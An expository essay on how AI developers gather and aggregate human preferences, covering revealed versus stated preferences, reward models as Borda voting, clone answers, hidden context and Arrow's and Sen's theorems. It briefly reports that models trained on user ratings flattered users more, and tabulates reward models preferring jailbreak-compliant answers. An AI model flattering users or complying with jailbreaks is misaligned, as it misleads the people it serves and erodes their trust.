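Some experiments find no average difference between real and hypothetical stakes. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (2026) argues that this is no reason to give up real stakes, because the effect an experimenter wants to measure can change even when the average does not. The same caution applies to reward models, because they learn from differences between answers.

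In 2018, Dries Bostyn and colleagues compared hypothetical choices with actual behavior in a moral dilemma. Participants faced two cages of live mice, one holding five and the other holding one. They believed that the five would get a painful but non-lethal shock unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Of those who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only read about the situation said they would. Participants' answers to other written dilemmas didn't predict whether they pressed the button.

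When the price people say they would pay differs from what they actually pay, the statement is fairly clearly the mistake, since the question was how much they would pay. The mouse experiment doesn't show which response was the mistake. Those who refused on paper may have misjudged themselves, or they may have stated a principle that people abandon under pressure.

### What a feed shows and what its readers want

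Social media companies mostly infer what users want from their behaviour. In 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger for two minutes or engage in some other way. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, checked whether users wanted the tweets this ranking showed them.

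The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had selected for each person while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then viewed both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Overall, participants wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary). But they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed far more anger than the chronological feed's, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all topics, the algorithm's tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard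 deviations each.

Twitter had found in its own tests that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. Users therefore favoured the algorithm in their behaviour, but in their survey answers they rated it only slightly better overall and worse on politics. Milli and colleagues didn't record how long their participants stayed on the site, so this compares a survey of one group with a company's tests on others. Their sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

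They then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person said they wanted most, out of about twenty collected. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. It had about as much hostility towards the other side. Even on reflection, people may want to read their own side.

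When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply, and the range of views was no narrower than in the other feeds. The tie-breaking rule came from the researchers' own judgment that hostility is bad, not from the clicks or the survey. The pool also held only about twenty tweets, far fewer than a platform can choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them.

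### Survey answers and ratings in PRISM

The PRISM dataset, whose written answers Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed, also contains the same people's ratings of live conversations. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) first asked 1,500 people to score how important qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity were to them. Participants then held about six conversations each. In each one, up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

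Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between these survey scores and the reasons people later gave for preferring an answer. They call the ratings "contextual" preferences because economists use "revealed preference" in a narrower sense.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used 29,347 ratings from 1,396 people in the dataset to test whether people reward the qualities they say matter to them. The result depended on how they measured each quality. They first used measures based on the text alone. For factuality, they counted numbers and capitalized words per hundred words. By these measures, stated priorities had no detectable average effect on ratings.

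They then measured each quality by the model's reputation, or how other participants had judged the model that wrote the answer. This time stated and revealed preferences matched modestly, as people who cared more about a quality gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found strong in it. A model with a good reputation for one quality usually had a good reputation for the rest, but some of the match remained after Chen and colleagues removed the effect of this general reputation. A gap between what people say they value and what they reward can therefore come partly from a poor measure of the qualities they named.

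Length had the strongest influence on ratings, although the survey had never asked about it. Longer answers scored higher, and answers with refusals or disclaimers scored lower. Participants did mention length in their written comments, and those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. These specific requests were a better guide to how much length affected their ratings than their scores for general qualities were.

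Neither stated nor revealed preferences helped much to predict which of two answers a particular person would rate higher. A model of what people generally like was right 65.8% of the time. Adding a person's survey scores or weights estimated from their past ratings brought no detectable improvement. The most useful personal information was the person's written feedback on other conversations, which added 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group's tastes added 1.11. Chen and colleagues also compared revealed and stated preferences directly in six tests, and revealed preferences did clearly better in only one.

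Behaviour did worse here than in the lottery experiment, probably because the tasks differ. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, whereas PRISM participants picked their own topics and had only a handful of conversations each. As a result, estimates from two halves of a person's ratings were almost uncorrelated (about 0.02). The reasons people gave for their choices were much more consistent, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76.

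Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later for *PRISM-X*. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed it still reflected their preferences. Each participant then talked to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which.

The researchers recorded several signs of which version a person liked best. Ratings and the price a person said they would pay identified the same favourite 72% of the time. People's reports matched their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first and how much they typed, only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The amount typed is ambiguous because people also write more to a model that has misunderstood them.

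### What counts as the right answer

Each of these comparisons needed a standard of correctness. Ellis and Huang used later choices, Chen and colleagues used later ratings, and Milli and colleagues used people's own verdicts on each tweet. If Milli and colleagues had used further engagement instead, Twitter's algorithm would probably have won easily, since its designers built it to predict engagement.

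Suppose a man tells his assistant to end their chats at midnight, then stays up later on eight of the next ten nights. An agent that has learned from his past behaviour predicts that he will stay and is right 80% of the time, while an agent that goes by his instruction predicts that he will leave and is right 20% of the time. Now suppose the agents are judged by what he says the next morning he had wanted. If he regrets all eight late nights and is glad of the two early ones, the agent that goes by his instruction is right every time and the other is never right.

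The standard still matters, though less, when the two kinds of evidence mostly agree, as in the lottery experiment. The statistician Leonard Savage, a leading theorist of expected utility, himself made choices that fit Allais's pattern. On reflection, he decided that he had made a mistake and changed his answer. Ellis and Huang's measure would count an agent as correct if it predicted a choice like Savage's first one.

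The same applies to the participants who seemed not to know which agent suited them. Someone may choose the agent with the prompt because they want it to follow their rule more faithfully than they do. Counting this as a mistake assumes that their later choices show what they really want. Ellis and Huang accept that a person's true preferences may be unclear when the two kinds of evidence differ, for instance because the person is impatient or wants to look good.

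Later reflection isn't a neutral standard either. It is another self-report, with the usual weaknesses, and people give up nothing by regretting a late night the next morning. Milli and colleagues' third feed also shows that people's considered wishes can be one-sided. As Armstrong and Mindermann proved, no amount of further observation can settle whether the late night or the regret is the mistake.

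A developer can still choose a standard to suit the job. An agent that bets someone's money should probably make the bets they would make themselves with the same money at stake. An assistant that someone talks to every day for years needs a different test, such as whether they are glad of its advice after living with the results. None of these studies collected that kind of evidence. In *PRISM-X*, the models trained on people's ratings flattered users more, and users rated flattery higher, so a test based on immediate ratings would have repeated OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o.

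The choice between revealed and stated preferences comes before any voting rule. Under the same rule, the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm selects would probably beat the chronological ones if engagement counted as votes, but they would lose if survey answers did.

### What developers put first

OpenAI has given priority to what people say. Under its Model Spec, which it reorganized in October 2026, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that the company sets and subject to human oversight, and should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of those values. The document's Chain of Command is a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. OpenAI says that it intends to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Someone has to decide which time is non-beneficial, and Kleinberg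 and colleagues' model showed that session length isn't enough to determine this.

The evidence partly supports this policy. Chen and colleagues found that specific requests, such as for shorter answers, matched people's later ratings. General priorities matched less well, and Ellis and Huang's participants did no better with a general description of their tastes than with two well-chosen examples. An instruction about the current task is therefore probably a better signal than a paragraph the user once typed into a settings page.

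Kirk and colleagues' returning participants also preferred to be asked. They rated methods that rely on explicit input, such as stated preferences and ratings, at 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits. This is a reason to put instructions first even where behaviour predicts slightly better, and users can also read and change an instruction.

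Models may weigh revealed and stated preferences differently. Ellis and Huang gave some agents both the choices and the prompt. When the two pointed to different answers, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang connect this difference with Anthropic's use of a written constitution and OpenAI's use of human feedback. That is a guess based on one model per company and one kind of task, and both companies now train towards written standards. If the prompt correctly predicted people's next choice in only about 44% of such cases, Claude gave it too much weight, at least by that measure.

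OpenAI's "ordinarily" allows for other evidence. An agent that had the traveller's instruction and past bookings could notice that the traveller had never accepted a long layover, and ask before buying the ticket.

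## The voting rule inside a pooled reward model

After a developer decides what counts as evidence of a person's preferences, training still has to pool that evidence across people. Conitzer and colleagues noted that, under idealized conditions, fitting one set of Bradley–Terry scores to everyone's comparisons ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. An answer's Borda score here is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn rival answer.

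### Why the fit ranks answers by Borda score

The proof relies on two idealized assumptions. The first is that annotators have compared every pair of answers to a prompt equally often, and so many times that the recorded share preferring each answer equals the true share. The second is that the reward model can give any answer any score without changing the others' scores.

Write P(X, Y) for the share of people who prefer X to Y, and σ(t) for the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^−t). Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimizing

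Loss = −Σ P(X, Y) × ln σ(r(X) − r(Y))

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different answers.

**Raise one score slightly.** The slope of ln σ(t) is 1 − σ(t). If r(X) rises a little, the loss from the comparisons between X and Y therefore changes at the rate

−P(X, Y) × [1 − σ(r(X) − r(Y))] + P(Y, X) × σ(r(X) − r(Y))

Since P(X, Y) and P(Y, X) add up to 1, this simplifies to σ(r(X) − r(Y)) − P(X, Y), the share of people the model predicts will prefer X minus the share who actually do.

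**Set the total to zero.** At the lowest loss, a small change in r(X) makes no difference, so these gaps cancel out across all of X's rivals:

Σ σ(r(X) − r(Y)) = Σ P(X, Y)

The right-hand side is X's Borda score multiplied by the number of rivals. The fit therefore matches each answer's average win rate, though it may get every individual pair wrong.

**Compare two answers.** Define f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(Z)), where Z now runs over all the answers, including X itself. X's comparison with itself adds σ(0), or ½, so

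f(r(X)) = ½ + (number of rivals) × Borda(X)

The function f is the same for every answer, and it always rises with t because each of its terms does. So X has a higher fitted score than Y exactly when X has a higher Borda score. ∎

The argument does not require people to choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, but it does require the loss to have a minimum. There is no minimum if, for example, everyone prefers one answer to all the others, because raising that answer's score always improves the fit. Developers can prevent this with a small penalty on large scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the ranking still follows Borda scores with the penalty, which only adds another increasing term to f.

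Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of win rates to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. The matching also carries over to direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model. If the compared answers come from the starting model, training raises an answer's probability by a larger factor when its Borda score against that model's other answers is higher.

### The pet example

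In the pet example, 55 of 100 people rank the answers A (no methods), B (mild methods, with a warning), C (methods with no warning), and 45 rank them B, C, A. Drawing a person and a rival at random gives these Borda scores:

- A: (0.55 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.55
- B: (0.45 + 1) / 2 = 0.725
- C: (0.45 + 0) / 2 = 0.225

If A's reward is fixed at 0, the fitted rewards are about 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. B wins, although 55 of 100 people prefer A to B.

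| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, and the first has the wrong winner because the model predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A. But each answer's average predicted win rate is right. For example, A's predicted win rates of 37% and 73% average 55%, as the proof requires.

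All 100 people rank C below B, so C had no chance of winning. Removing C leaves only the 55 to 45 contest between A and B, which A wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about either.

### For and against Borda

A supporter of Borda would say that C did carry information. The 55 people place A one step above B, while the 45 place it two steps below, with C in between. On this reading, C's position shows that the minority objects to A more strongly than the majority likes it. Stanford states the idea precisely as a condition that Borda satisfies: the collective choice may switch from one answer to another only if somebody changes the order of the two or the number of options they place between them.

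The rule therefore favours broadly acceptable answers. B is nobody's last choice, and a company that must give everyone the same answer could reasonably want that. Critics usually complain that such a rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others can't stand.

Borda can also favour a bland answer over one with a much higher average value. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value answer X at 10 and the rest at 0. Answer Y is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, and Z is worth 2 to everyone. X has an average value of 6, against 2.8 for Y, and a majority prefers X to each of the others. Borda still puts Y first, because 90% of people prefer Y to Z, while only 60% prefer X to Z.

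The yardstick argument also has a weakness. The number of ranks between two options shows how strongly someone prefers one to the other only if the options are spread out sensibly, and in AI training the options are whatever answers a model produced.

The choice of which pairs to compare can also change the winner. Stanford warns that annotation projects may oversample some kinds of answer, such as long or controversial ones. This would do no harm if a single set of Bradley–Terry scores described the pooled choices, because the fit would recover those scores from any good mix of pairs. No such set describes the pet example, where A overtakes B once annotators compare A with B more than four and a half times as often as they make each of the other two comparisons. A developer who sent close calls back for extra labels could change the winner without knowing it.

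### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Halpern and colleagues point out that the common practice of training on the majority's label for each pair changes the voting rule. The proof still holds, but each P(X, Y) is now 1 or 0, so an answer's average win rate is the fraction of its rivals that it beats by majority. Ranking answers by this fraction is Copeland's rule.

Under Copeland's rule, A wins the pet example with two victories to B's one and C's none, and deleting C no longer changes the winner. Copeland always picks an answer that beats every rival by majority, while Borda does not always do so. However, Copeland counts a 51 to 49 win as much as a unanimous one, and several answers can tie when majority preferences form a cycle.

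In practice, the label comes from a handful of annotators, who may not side with the majority of the population. This puts training between the two rules. In the pet example, A beats B only if the panel's majority picks A over B more than two-thirds of the time. A single annotator picks A 55% of the time, a panel of three picks it 57% of the time and a panel of 17 picks it 66% of the time, so B wins in all three cases. A panel of 19 picks A 67% of the time, so A wins. The number of annotators per comparison can therefore change which answer the model prefers, as well as affecting the budget and data quality.

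### Near-duplicate answers

A chatbot asked the same question twenty times may express one idea in a dozen wordings. Voting theorists call these paraphrases clones.

Clones distort Borda scores. Suppose the candidate list contains one copy each of B and C and several paraphrases of A, and people have no preference among the paraphrases. Even if no annotator's opinion changes, B wins when there is one copy of A, A and B tie when there are eight, and A wins when there are nine. This happens because B usually loses to each extra copy, while the copies of A split their contests with one another evenly.

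Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) formally define the missing property in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They represent answers as points in a space where similar answers lie close together. A training method is robust if, for any tolerance, adding an answer close enough to an existing one shifts every score by no more than that tolerance. They prove that the standard fit is not robust in this sense.

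Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. In their example, the space is a square, and answers at three of its corners get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a near-copy beside the third answer, the copy gets 0.395 and the original 0.025. Their combined weight of 0.42 is close to the 0.375 that the original had alone, and the other two weights barely change. These changes get smaller as the copy moves closer to the original.

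Procaccia and colleagues tested this on the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest reward until the researchers added near-duplicates, after which art did. With the weights, the rewards were about the same on both datasets. The researchers present this as an illustration of the danger. It doesn't show how often clones cause trouble in real training data, and real descriptions of Paris may not divide so neatly by topic.

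The remedy also depends on how similarity is measured. Halpern and colleagues note that it removes the need to find duplicates but requires specifying when two answers count as close. Two answers about vaccines may share nearly every word but differ in the one that matters. The weighting also doesn't solve the problem of irrelevant options in general, because the weighted fit ranks answers by a weighted Borda score. If A, B and C are equally far apart, their weights are equal and including C still makes B win.

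### Reversing a unanimous preference

If the reward model can score each answer independently, the fit at least satisfies unanimity, meaning that it scores X above Y when everyone prefers X to Y. Anyone who prefers Y to some third answer also prefers X to it, so X has the higher Borda score.

A real reward model computes every score from the same parameters, so it can judge answers that nobody has rated, but it can't set each answer's score independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest version, where each answer is a list of numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Each person also ranks answers by a weighted sum, with their own weights. The paper proves that Bradley–Terry fitting and a broad family of similar methods can score one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first.

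Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why with a small example, though the numbers here are mine. There are three answers, and one person values each at half its first feature plus its second.

| Answer | Features | Value to the person | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Q | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| R | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

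The person prefers R to Q, but the fitted model ranks Q above R. The case limits the size of the reward model's weights (their squares must add up to 1), so a larger weight on one feature means a smaller weight on the other. Both comparisons involving P depend mainly on the first feature, and the loss falls as the model becomes more confident about them. Q and R are so alike that ranking them in the wrong order barely raises the loss. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, with weights of about 1.00 and 0.06. The person's own weights, scaled to meet the same limit, would order all three answers correctly but have a higher loss.

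When several people disagree, their disagreement limits the weights without anyone having to impose a limit. If some prefer X to Y and others prefer Y to X, a large gap between the two scores increases the training loss whichever way it points. Fitting the disputed pairs can then take priority over fitting a pair on which everyone agrees.

Hollender and Kraiczy think this matters more when the voters are principles in a written constitution than when they are hundreds of annotators, who rarely all agree. With only three principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one answer will often beat another on all of them, and a reward model that scores the losing answer higher is hard to defend.

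Their paper shows that a more flexible reward model is not guaranteed to prevent the reversal. It can still happen when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and a bound on its parameters. But the datasets in their proof grow with the model, and for polynomials of degree 10 the construction uses 112 carefully placed answers. For every fixed size of model, some dataset causes the reversal, but this does not mean that a given dataset causes it in every model. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the design behind today's language models.

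Changing the data can restore agreement with unanimous preferences. Each comparison has a direction (which features differ, and in what proportions) and a length (by how much). If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal length, and at least two people weight the features differently, a weighted-sum reward fitted in the usual way never reverses a unanimous preference, even between answers that nobody has compared. With such symmetrical data, rotating the model's weight vector towards a person's own always reduces that person's share of the loss. If the fitted model contradicted a unanimous preference, some rotation would bring its weights closer to everyone's at once and lower the total loss, so it could not have been the best fit.

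Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling before computing the loss. Covering all directions evenly is harder, and may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones. Both conditions matter, since the guarantee can fail when directions are covered evenly but lengths vary. Even with ideal data, the fitted model may disagree with a ranking that a majority supports on every pair. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault, because a rule that followed the majority exactly would have to switch from one group's weights to the other's when support passed 50%.

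Ge and colleagues designed an alternative rule that combines Copeland's with a ban on reversing unanimous preferences. It satisfies both the Pareto condition and agreement with majorities, but it doesn't work by minimizing a loss, so it is harder to fit into existing training. They also prove that any rule for weighted-sum rewards that uses only majority labels, meaning which option wins each majority contest, must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. All these results show which failures are possible, but none measures how often they occur in deployed reward models.

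### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat differences in annotators' tastes as one case of what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's judgment but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Other examples are the annotator's income, their mood, and the instructions they were following.

They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for low-income students. Their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which saves most users a little time but deprives poorer students of advice they badly need.

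More data of the same kind can't reveal the difference. If half the people gain 3 from an answer that mentions the grants and half lose 1, the answer does good on average. If half gain 1 and half lose 3, it does harm on average. In both cases half the people prefer that answer, so the comparisons look identical.

To study the effect of hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic. Some annotators chose the more helpful and honest of two answers, and others chose the less harmful one. The two groups saw different kinds of prompt, so a reward model could use the prompt to predict which standard applied. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a small 2023 model that is now well out of date.

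They tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something it should refuse. One answer in each pair was safe and the other complied with the jailbreak.

| Reward model | Preferred the unsafe answer | Picked the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
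| Trained on harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, with a range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged by the low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Pooling the two standards produced a reward model that scored the unsafe answer higher a quarter of the time. The last two rows show the researchers' remedy, distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each answer a spread of possible scores instead of one. A wide spread suggests that people judged the answer by conflicting standards. The method detected the conflict in the pooled labels. The answers themselves accounted for 63% of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels and 53% with harmlessness labels, but only 41% with both.

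The spread works as a safeguard only if the developer uses it. When answers were judged by their average score, the new model preferred unsafe ones more often than the ordinary model did. The improvement came from judging each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, which lowered helpfulness by two points. This is a strong change of voting rule because it gives something close to a veto to whichever standard rates an answer worst. Such a veto is easy to accept for instructions for crime, but the same rule could let users who find the Pell Grant advice tiresome block it.

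The experiment used a deliberately severe conflict and measured reward models, not finished chatbots. If developers know which standard each annotator used, they can train a separate model for each standard and combine the models openly. The method is more useful when nobody recorded the difference, for instance because two annotators read the same instructions differently.

### From scores to behaviour

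How often the trained model gives each answer depends on more than the answers' ranking. Suppose the starting model in the pet example was equally likely to give A, B or C. If β, the strength of the push towards high scores, is 1, the trained model gives B 55% of the time, A 33% and C 12%. If β is 10, it gives B more than 99% of the time. Optimization has amplified the Borda winner, though only 45 people in 100 rank it first. With reliable majority labels, optimization would amplify the majority's choice in the same way, as in the earlier example with two answers.

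*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where the trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. If 51% of people prefer one answer and training maximizes the reward alone, the model always gives that answer. The paper cites an earlier finding by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues that language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion.

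The usual restraint, which keeps the trained model near its starting point, has a bias of its own. Take two answers, and let m be the share of people who prefer the first and s the starting model's probability of giving it. With β at 1, the trained model's probability is

s × m / [s × m + (1 − s) × (1 − m)]

If the starting model is evenly balanced, the result is m, so the trained model matches the annotators. But if 55% of people prefer the first answer, training raises the model's probability of giving it from 10% to only 12%, or from 90% to 92%. When the starting model leans heavily one way, even a perfect reward model barely changes the outcome, and the dominant answer may be the one the minority prefers.

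Lopsided starting points seem to be common. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and the even older OPT-1.3B, the starting model usually put nearly all its probability on one of the two, while the reward model's preferences were much more spread out. They suspect length is the cause, since each extra word lowers an answer's probability.

They propose replacing the pull towards the starting model with a bonus for variety, chosen so that each answer's probability is proportional to e^score. In the two-answer case, the model then reproduces the annotators' 55 to 45 split exactly. With the first version, OPT-1.3B began to produce gibberish, because nonsense strings vastly outnumber sensible answers and the reward model had never learned to reject them. The second version applies the bonus only to answers that the starting model finds reasonably likely. This reduced the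 mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

This method inherits the reward model's errors and also has a clone problem. It assigns probability to each wording rather than each view, so if nine paraphrases of A and one version of B all had the same score, the model would express A nine times out of ten.

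## What the impossibility theorems rule out

In the pet example, whether A or B won under the Borda count depended on the hopeless answer C, and Copeland's rule can leave answers tied. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that every ranking rule has some fault of this kind, and others have since drawn conclusions about AI alignment from his theorem. How much follows for alignment depends on the theorem's exact conditions.

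### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered rules that turn the rankings of two or more people into one collective ranking of three or more options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theorem, no rule meets all five of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Ordering: the collective ranking covers every pair of options and is transitive, so if it puts X above Y and Y above Z, it puts X above Z.
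- Pareto: if everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y.
- No dictator: there is no one person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else thinks.

The full proof takes some work, but a weaker result has a short proof. The weaker result replaces the last condition with a stronger one, that the rule must treat all people alike and all options alike. The short proof starts with three equal groups.

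| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B | C |
| Second choice | B | C | A |
| Last choice | C | A | B |

Suppose two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, a pattern known as Condorcet's paradox or a majority cycle. A voting rule that satisfies independence and equal treatment must handle all three pairs in the same way. Letting the larger side win puts A above B above C above A, which is not a ranking, and letting the smaller side win only reverses the cycle. The rule must therefore declare a tie whenever two-thirds of people disagree with one-third.

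Now let the groups rank the options ABC, ACB and BAC. Two-thirds prefer A to B, so those two tie. Two-thirds prefer B to C, so those tie as well, and transitivity then makes A tie with C. But everyone prefers A to C, so the Pareto condition puts A above C, which is a contradiction. ∎

Arrow's own theorem is stronger because it allows a rule to favour some people or some options, as long as nobody is a dictator.

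### Why one score can't express a cycle

A reward model gives each answer a number, so its scores always form a ranking. It can't agree with majorities that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because that would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) quantifies the mismatch. Under Bradley–Terry, matching a two-to-one preference requires a gap of ln 2, about 0.69, between two scores. Matching all three would require r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) to add up to 2.08, but they always add up to zero.

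The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. Later training on these scores favours none of them, so the starting model's tendencies determine which answer users see. Equal scores are defensible because the three answers have equal claims, but they hide people's two-to-one split on every pair.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove more generally that if no pair is exactly tied, some set of scores agrees with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. Training may still fail to find those scores. In the pet example, the majorities rank A first, B second and C third, but the standard fit puts B first.

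### From Arrow and Sen to "universal alignment"

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) uses Arrow's theorem and a related one by Amartya Sen to argue that RLHF cannot align an AI system with everyone. RLHF combines annotators' rankings of outputs, and Mishra reads Arrow's theorem as showing that no voting rule can do this in a way that aligns the system with everyone while treating each annotator equally.

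Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out treating every annotator equally, since the Borda rule does this by giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives. Mishra's list of conditions also leaves out universal domain. The theorem fails without it, because majority voting meets all the other conditions for some restricted sets of preferences.

In Mishra's example, 30% of annotators rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Counting first choices elects output 2. Eliminating the output with the fewest first choices and recounting elects output 1, by 55% to 45%. The rankings also form a majority cycle, which shows that a cycle doesn't require every majority to reach two-thirds. Two companies with identical annotators could end up with different models if they used different voting rules, which supports Mishra's recommendation that developers publish theirs.

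Sen's theorem concerns individual rights. In the encyclopedia's version, no rule that accepts all possible preferences and avoids cycles can both satisfy Pareto and give at least two people the final say over one private matter each. Sen's example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for no one to read it. Prude's first choice is for no one to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for Lewd to read it.

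If each man decides whether he himself reads, then Lewd reading ranks above nobody reading, and nobody reading ranks above Prude reading. But both men prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading, so the Pareto condition ranks Prude reading above Lewd reading, which makes the ranking circular.

Mishra's AI example doesn't produce a contradiction between shared preferences and private choices. Two annotators rank the statements that a political party is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. One ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". The collective ranking "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist" respects the one preference they share and both private choices Mishra wants to protect.

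Sen's conflict arises when people have preferences about each other's private choices. If an assistant can answer different users differently, a user who wants to avoid language they consider racist, another of Mishra's examples, doesn't have to outvote anyone. But if other people also care what that user's assistant says, the theorem applies, and the developer must either override a preference that everyone shares or take a private choice away from someone. Some critics argue that Sen's condition is a poor definition of a right.

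The two theorems show that each rule fails for some combination of preferences, but not whether a model's users have such preferences. They therefore don't support Mishra's conclusion that any system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

*Mission Impossible* (2026) makes a simpler case against universal moral alignment that doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem. It correctly argues that when groups hold coherent but conflicting moral judgments about the same action in the same context, no single policy can satisfy them all, except in degenerate cases. The conflict can arise with only two options, as when one group thinks an assistant must refuse a request and another thinks it must help. But the groups may still accept a compromise policy that doesn't satisfy all of them.

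### Ways around the theorem

A language model has to choose an answer, which is easier than ranking all of them. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers, in which one beats each of the others by 51% to 53% while the other three form a cycle. A developer who only wants the best answer can ignore that cycle. With the three equal groups, however, every answer loses to another, so there is no best answer.

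The developer could also accept a partial ranking that puts one answer above another only when everyone agrees. In the pet example, this ranks B above C but leaves A and B unranked, and that is the comparison the developer needs to settle. Requiring transitivity for strict preferences but not for ties doesn't help much either. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that the rule then creates an oligarchy, a group that can impose whatever its members agree on and whose members each have a veto.

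The model could treat the three groups alike by giving each answer a third of the time. But whichever answer a user gets, two-thirds of people would have preferred a particular alternative. The same question would also get different answers on different days, which is tolerable when the difference is in tone but much less so when it is in whether to help with something dangerous. More refined methods, such as maximal lotteries, set the probabilities using the size of each majority.

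Another way to avoid the impossibility is to record how strongly people feel. Sen showed that this works only if the ratings can be compared between people. If each annotator rates answers from 0 to 10 on a private scale, the impossibility remains. It disappears if developers can compare people's levels of satisfaction or the size of their gains and losses, or even if people's scales share only a zero point. Developers then have to defend that comparison to the person whose loss counted for less. Bradley–Terry scores don't provide such a comparison, because they don't measure how much people care.

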